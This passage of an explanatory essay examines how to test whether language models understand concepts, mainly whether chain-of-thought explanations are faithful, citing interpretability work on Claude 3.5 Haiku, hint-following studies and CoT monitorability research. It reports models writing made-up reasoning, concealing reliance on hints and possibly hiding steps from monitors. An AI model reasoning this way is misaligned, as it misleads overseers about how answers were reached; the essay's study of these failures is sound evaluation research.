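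In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 described the drone as flying partly along the river, and its answer would have been right for that path. So the model had apparently misread the drawing and then used correct physics. Tufino and colleagues traced most of the models' errors to misread diagrams. The test therefore understated what the models knew about relative motion, whereas the potemkin argument is about tests that overstate what models know. But Gemini 3 Flash chose the right answer to another question in all 30 of its responses, even though it misdescribed the drawing in 23 of them.

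The models' wrong answers also differed from the students'. Across the three models, there were 20 cases in which a model got a question wrong at least once. In 7 of them, the model's most common wrong answer was also the students' most common one. But in all 9 cases where a model gave the same wrong answer at least 40% of the time, the students' most common mistake was different. Tufino and colleagues also found that each model's errors were concentrated on fewer options than the students' were. This is partly because they compared one model answering 30 times with 267 different people, and one student answering the same question 30 times would presumably be consistent too.

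GPT-5.2 ran without its reasoning mode in the main test. With reasoning on, its average rose to about 85%, but its score on the drone question stayed near zero.

Psychologists say a test has measurement invariance between two groups if members of either group with the same level of the skill have the same chance of giving each answer. *Position* (2025), a paper that opposes evaluating AI with human tests, treats this as necessary for any valid comparison between people and models. The drone question doesn't meet this condition, because a model that seems to know the physics scores 0%, far below students who probably know less.

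The condition also fails when models take personality tests. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises a study in which three models took a standard questionnaire. They tended to agree with contradictory statements, as if somebody claimed to be both outgoing and reserved. Their answers did not show the five distinct personality traits that the questionnaire reliably separates in people.

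A tester could try to build keystone sets for models by collecting their errors first, as teachers do with students. This is difficult because models differ from one another and don't stay in use for long. On the drone question, Gemini 3 Flash was right 93% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 40% and GPT-5.2 never. Google withdrew the tested version of Gemini 3 Pro less than four months after releasing it. Students' misunderstandings of relative motion presumably change far more slowly.

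### Mistakes that people make too

The potemkin study had no human comparison group. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students also memorise definitions without being able to apply them. The geometry pupils in New York did this with whole proofs, and some programming students can't explain code they wrote themselves. If people who define a concept correctly often fail to use it, a correct definition doesn't show that a person understands the concept either, and the models' failures don't show that they misunderstand in ways people don't.

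Mancoridis and colleagues answer that the tasks weren't too hard for people, and give examples of errors that someone who understood the concept wouldn't make. But they picked those examples to make this point. The LessWrong post still treats the results as some evidence that models generalise badly, and suggests that people would fail less often. That seems likely for haikus, but less likely for judging whether a stranger on Reddit shows "naive cynicism". Researchers could test this fairly easily by asking students to define the same concepts and do the same tasks, then looking only at those whose definitions were correct.

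Another objection is that the errors may be ordinary lapses. Under the formal definition, one wrong judgement anywhere in $\mathcal{X}$ means that $f$ differs from $f^*$. By that standard hardly any programmer understands recursion, since everyone sometimes loses count of the calls. Repeating a question helps to distinguish lapses from misunderstandings, because only a misunderstanding should persist across attempts. GPT-5.2's 30 identical answers about the drone were clearly not lapses. The potemkin study's generating task gave each model one attempt per concept, so it can't make this distinction.

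Using a concept can also require knowledge that defining it doesn't. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) deals with a similar problem in stories about people. It separates questions about what a character believes from questions about what the character will do, and defines the gap as

$$\Delta_{\text{gap}} = \text{accuracy on beliefs} - \text{accuracy on applications}$$

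A model that scores 90% on beliefs and 70% on applications has a gap of 20 points. But predicting what someone will do also takes common sense and knowledge of causes, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean the model failed to understand the belief. A model can also have no gap because it does badly on both, for example by scoring 30% on each.

Models may also be poor at noticing their own errors, which matters for any test in which they judge themselves. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), models worked with invented laws of physics and then assessed their own work. They missed the error in 22 of the 30 trials that contained one. The sample is small, but it suggests that self-judgement was still unreliable in mid-2026.

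### Whether right answers are enough

In the potemkin argument, understanding a concept means judging every relevant statement correctly. This definition covers a model's answers but not how the model produces them. Someone who thinks understanding is just the ability to use a concept correctly can therefore accept the argument and conclude that models need longer and more varied tests. The deeper disagreement is about whether a system that got everything right would understand the concept.

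On the behavioural view, such a system would understand. We credit other people with understanding because of what they say and do, without examining their brains. If a machine could define recursion, trace any recursive program, write new ones and find its own mistakes, it is hard to see what else understanding would require. On this view, it would be prejudice to deny that the machine understands just because it works differently inside. The philosopher Michael Dummett held that a robot which behaved in all the ways essential to speaking a language would have as good a claim to know it as a human speaker.

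The opposing view is that the process matters too. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), supported it with an imaginary machine that can hold any typed conversation of up to an hour. A large team of programmers lists every possible conversation in which one side's replies are sensible. Each time somebody types a sentence, the machine picks a listed conversation that begins with the conversation so far and types the next sentence from it. Its answers would be as good as a person's, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking before the conversation began.

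Block compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. His play looks brilliant until you find out how he does it. Block doesn't think his argument is prejudiced against unfamiliar minds, because it rules out only one kind of process. He accepts that Martians who reasoned by very different methods could still be intelligent.

The obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block uses a rough figure of $10^{15}$ meaningful 20-word sentences, which gives $(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$ possible conversations of 100 sentences, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be conceivable, because the behavioural view is a claim about what intelligence is. A behaviourist could add that a system must avoid such an enormous search to count as intelligent, but that is already a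 condition on its internal process. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues instead that the machine's linguistic behaviour itself shows that it lacks intelligence.

The disagreement affects what a test score is evidence of. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) compares two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls. One looks up past measurements in a table and scores 83% on the test. The other uses the formula $d = \tfrac{1}{2} g t^2$, which ignores air resistance, and scores 76%. Someone who equates understanding with the test score would prefer the table, while someone who examines how each system works would prefer the formula, because it captures how distance depends on time.

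A new question can often settle such a case without anyone looking inside the system. If the table has entries only for whole seconds, it has no answer for 1.5 seconds, while the formula gives about 11 metres. So people who disagree about what understanding is can still agree that the formula is better, as long as they count performance on new questions. Chen, Grimm and colleagues don't take a side, and recommend that anyone who claims a system understands something state which kind they mean.

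For a teacher or an AI developer, Block's machine is mainly a warning about short, predictable tests. Nobody can store every conversation, but a model can easily store the answers to a published exam or learn a shortcut that works on all the usual exercises. Changing the base case of `total` would expose the imaginary model that recognises functions by their shape. Other shortcuts might still work after that change and fail only on programs that nobody thought to put in the test. This is the main practical reason to examine how a model reached its answers as well as whether they are correct.

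## Whether a model's explanation shows how it got the answer

An obvious way to find out how a model reached an answer is to ask it, as an examiner asks students about their code. Lehtinen, Koutcheme and Hellas (2024), in *Let's Ask AI About Their Programs*, tried this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 wrote 60 short Python programs, and software generated 399 multiple-choice questions about them, similar to those students get about their own programs. GPT-3.5 answered 69% correctly and GPT-4 88%. In earlier studies, students correctly answered only 30% to 50% of questions that required tracing a program, while GPT-4 scored 70% on one type of tracing question and 86% on another.

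Newer models would presumably score higher, but one kind of mistake is still instructive. GPT-4 usually gave its answer first and the explanation afterwards. In 14 of its 47 wrong answers, the explanation began correctly and then turned false in a way that supported the answer. One question asked for the last line of this loop:

```python
for num in numbers:          # line 4
    if num > 0:              # line 5
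        sum_positive += num  # line 6
        count += 1           # line 7
```

The right answer is line 7. GPT-4 chose line 6. It explained that lines 6 and 7 are both inside the loop, but still concluded that the loop ends on line 6. It seems to have fitted the explanation to the answer.

An explanation is faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer. Checking this requires evidence of the process other than the explanation. Researchers can look for that evidence in the calculations inside a model, but an examiner has no similar way to inspect a student's thinking.

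### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Their method has three steps:

1. They train a second, more readable model to imitate the calculations inside the original. It consists of 30 million features, many of which respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9.
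2. For a single question, they record which features are active and how strongly each one influences the others and the answer. They drop the minor ones and group similar ones by hand, which leaves a diagram of how the model may have reached its answer.
3. They test the diagram on the original model by suppressing or swapping features, to see whether the answer changes as the diagram predicts.

When a model added 36 and 59, researchers found that it ran calculations in parallel. One path estimated the sum, combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get "the sum is near 92". Another computed only the last digit, using the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which was the model's answer.

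Interventions mostly supported this account. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path failed but the rough estimate was still intact. The model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91. The diagram is therefore a good approximation, but incomplete.

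The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. They checked that the model had used the same features in this conversation as when it was given the sum alone. The reply is partly accurate, because the model did use the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5. But they found that it had made a rough estimate instead of carrying the 1.

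The reply correctly describes the school method of addition. This is good evidence that the model knows the method, but not that it used it. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to two separate kinds of learning. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but it learned its own way of adding without being given a description of it.

### Reasoning written before the answer

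An explanation that comes after the answer can't have influenced it. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, in what is called a chain of thought, and this text can affect the answer. Lindsey and colleagues found that a chain of thought is only sometimes faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model got the answer. When Haiku needed the square root of 0.64, it worked out the square root of 64 internally, as its written steps implied. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, it wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none, and the researchers found no sign of a real calculation.

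In another version, the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model had to find a cosine and then multiply it by 5, so it divided 4 by 5 internally and wrote 0.8 as the cosine. The correct value is about 0.76 (with the angle in radians). When the researchers changed the user's answer, the model changed its written reasoning to reach the new one. To someone reading only the text, the model would have appeared to calculate its answer, though it had started from the user's.

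Other researchers test faithfulness on a larger scale without looking inside the model. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 openly available models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. If a model switched to that answer, Young counted the hint as having influenced it. Models switched in 10,276 cases with the five kinds of hint in the table. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the model's written reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. A second method searched the reasoning for keywords and passed unclear cases to three other models.

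| Hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgement | Acknowledged, by the keyword method |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the data attached to the question | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
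| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

Claude judged that the models left out the hint in about three cases in ten. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with a model's size.

The two columns differ most for the hint that gives a professor's opinion. A model that mentions the opinion and then argues for the same answer on other grounds passes a keyword search, but it hasn't said that the opinion determined its answer. Nobody checked either method against human judgements. The wording of the hints probably matters too. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, but reports that Yanda Chen and others got 39% for the same model in 2025 using less explicit hints.

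*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, a paper from December 2025, argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint that a professor favors option B might prompt a model to look at B again and find an argument that leads it to choose B. An explanation that gave only this argument would be incomplete, but the argument would still have produced the answer. Young's figures are therefore better evidence of how often models leave out the hint than of how often their reasoning is made up.

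But an explanation can mislead a tester even by leaving something out. In an experiment in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a model trained on arithmetic problems with hints, 75% of which were correct, so it could get about 75% of the answers right by copying the hints, without being able to do the arithmetic. Under ordinary training, it increasingly followed wrong hints but seldom mentioned them. Changes to the training made it mention the hints more often and follow the wrong ones less often.

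### When a model has to write its steps down

Written reasoning seems to be more trustworthy when a model can't get the answer without it. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested this on eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, using science questions that each model could normally answer. A simple hint stated a wrong answer, while a complex hint required the model to work it out, for instance by finding the remainder when 7 × 13 + 4 is divided by 4 (an invented example).

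All eleven models followed simple hints to some extent, often without mentioning them. GPT-5.5 chose the hinted answer without acknowledging the hint 38 percentage points more often than it chose that answer with no hint. With complex hints, this difference fell to 5 points for GPT-5.5 and was close to zero for most models. Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints, but nearly always acknowledged doing so.

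These results don't prove that needing to calculate forced the models to show their reasoning. A model may also have ignored a complex hint because it couldn't work it out, or because writing out the steps made it less willing to follow the hint. Some models can also do difficult calculations without writing out the steps. On multi-digit multiplication, Opus 4.8's accuracy fell by at most 12 points when it had to answer immediately, while GPT-5.5's fell by 44 to 56. If models keep improving at this, they will need written steps for fewer problems. The models usually wrote the steps down even when they could have worked out a hint silently, but Dhoot and colleagues warn that they might stop doing so if training rewards hiding the steps.

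For a programming test, this suggests giving more weight to the written steps when a model traces a long, unfamiliar program than when it justifies a one-line fix. But long reasoning isn't always needed to reach the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Boppana and others showing that models can go on writing long after they have settled on an answer.

### Models' reports about their own states

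A model might explain its reasoning faithfully if it could observe its own internal activity. To test whether models can do this, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added the activity pattern for a concept to a running model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time, with almost no false alarms.

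Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that a model could succeed by detecting that something is odd, without identifying the oddity as internal. They repeated the experiment on openly available models and added trials that changed only the prompt, telling the model that it was obsessed with some topic. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B detected the internal changes fairly well, but often labelled the odd prompts as internal changes too. When the researchers added "someone manipulated the text" as a possible answer, neither model could reliably distinguish internal changes from changes to the prompt.

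The original test thus lacked discriminant evidence, because it didn't show that the reports respond to internal changes rather than to other oddities. Singh and colleagues conclude only that tests of this kind haven't established self-knowledge, not that models lack it. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (September 2026) goes somewhat further. It changed internal activity while keeping the text fixed, and found evidence of a causal link between the change and the model's report. That still isn't enough for Singh and colleagues, since a simple alarm triggered by overly strong activity would also have such a link. Noticing an added concept is also a much narrower ability than describing how one wrote a program.

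### What carries over from the oral exam

People also give inaccurate accounts of their own thinking. Singh and colleagues cite a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson for the finding that people often make up explanations of their own behaviour. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) cites research in which people failed to notice that somebody had swapped the outcome of a choice they had just made. So Claude's account of carrying the 1 doesn't by itself distinguish it from people. An adult who adds 60 to 36 and takes away 1 might also describe the school method if a child asked.

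This doesn't weaken oral exams on code much, because they don't rely on students' memories of writing it. When the examiner at Bar-Ilan asked why a signal handler was empty, the student may have thought of the reasons only then, but the answer still showed what the student understood about signals. A student who got a loop to work by trial and error, and can now explain what it does with an empty list, deserves the credit.

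An examiner can mark a model's explanations in the same way, as further answers. If a model predicts that the highest-temperature function will return 0 for `[-5, -2]` and explains why, it has reasoned correctly about that function, however it produced the code. The examiner can check the prediction by running the program. But the examiner can't infer general understanding from a few good answers, as they could with a person, because a keystone set for people may miss a model's misunderstandings.

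Explanations can also help predict what a model will do next. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a second model tried to predict how the first would answer a related question, and seeing the first model's explanation improved the predictions for every model tested. However, an explanation can predict answers well without describing how the model gets them. For example, a reader who sees Claude's account of carrying would correctly expect it to be able to add 47 and 38 too. Claude's mistakes might reveal more about how it adds, because somebody who forgets to carry in 36 + 59 gets 85, while a model with a poor rough estimate might get either 85 or 105.

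### What internal inspection adds

Looking inside a model can help show whether it worked out an answer or remembered it, which test scores often can't do. Lindsey and colleagues had Haiku complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found features for Texas linking Dallas to Austin. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so it had used the intermediate step and wasn't only remembering "Austin" from a similar sentence. They also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut alongside the reasoning.

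The addition study provides similar evidence. The features for adding 6 and 9 were also active when Haiku filled in the year of a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers swapped in the features for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. The model's use of the same features in a setting that doesn't look like arithmetic is good evidence of a general ability to add, which a high score on a list of sums couldn't have shown.

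So far the method works only on small examples. It gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for about a quarter of the questions they tried, and the published cases are the successes. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and that a person needs a few hours to understand the results even for a prompt of a few dozen words. A SWE-bench task can involve thousands of lines of code. The method also leaves gaps in the cases it explains. In the cosine example, it shows how the model used the suggested answer but not why the model attended to the suggestion.

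Simpler methods need less work per question. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from a model's internal activity. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin found that probes could predict, before a model had written any reasoning, whether it would use a hint. The probes did as well as a language model that read the complete reasoning afterwards. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026), Wang, He and colleagues trained a classifier on traces of how concepts develop inside a model and used it to find where written reasoning becomes unfaithful.

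To train a probe to detect memorised code, researchers would first need programs that they know the model memorised and others that they know it worked out. They could produce both by training two copies of a small model and including the solutions in only one copy's training data. The probe might not work on a much larger model, and outsiders would have trouble testing whether it does, since they generally can't access the internals of the commercial models that people use to write code.
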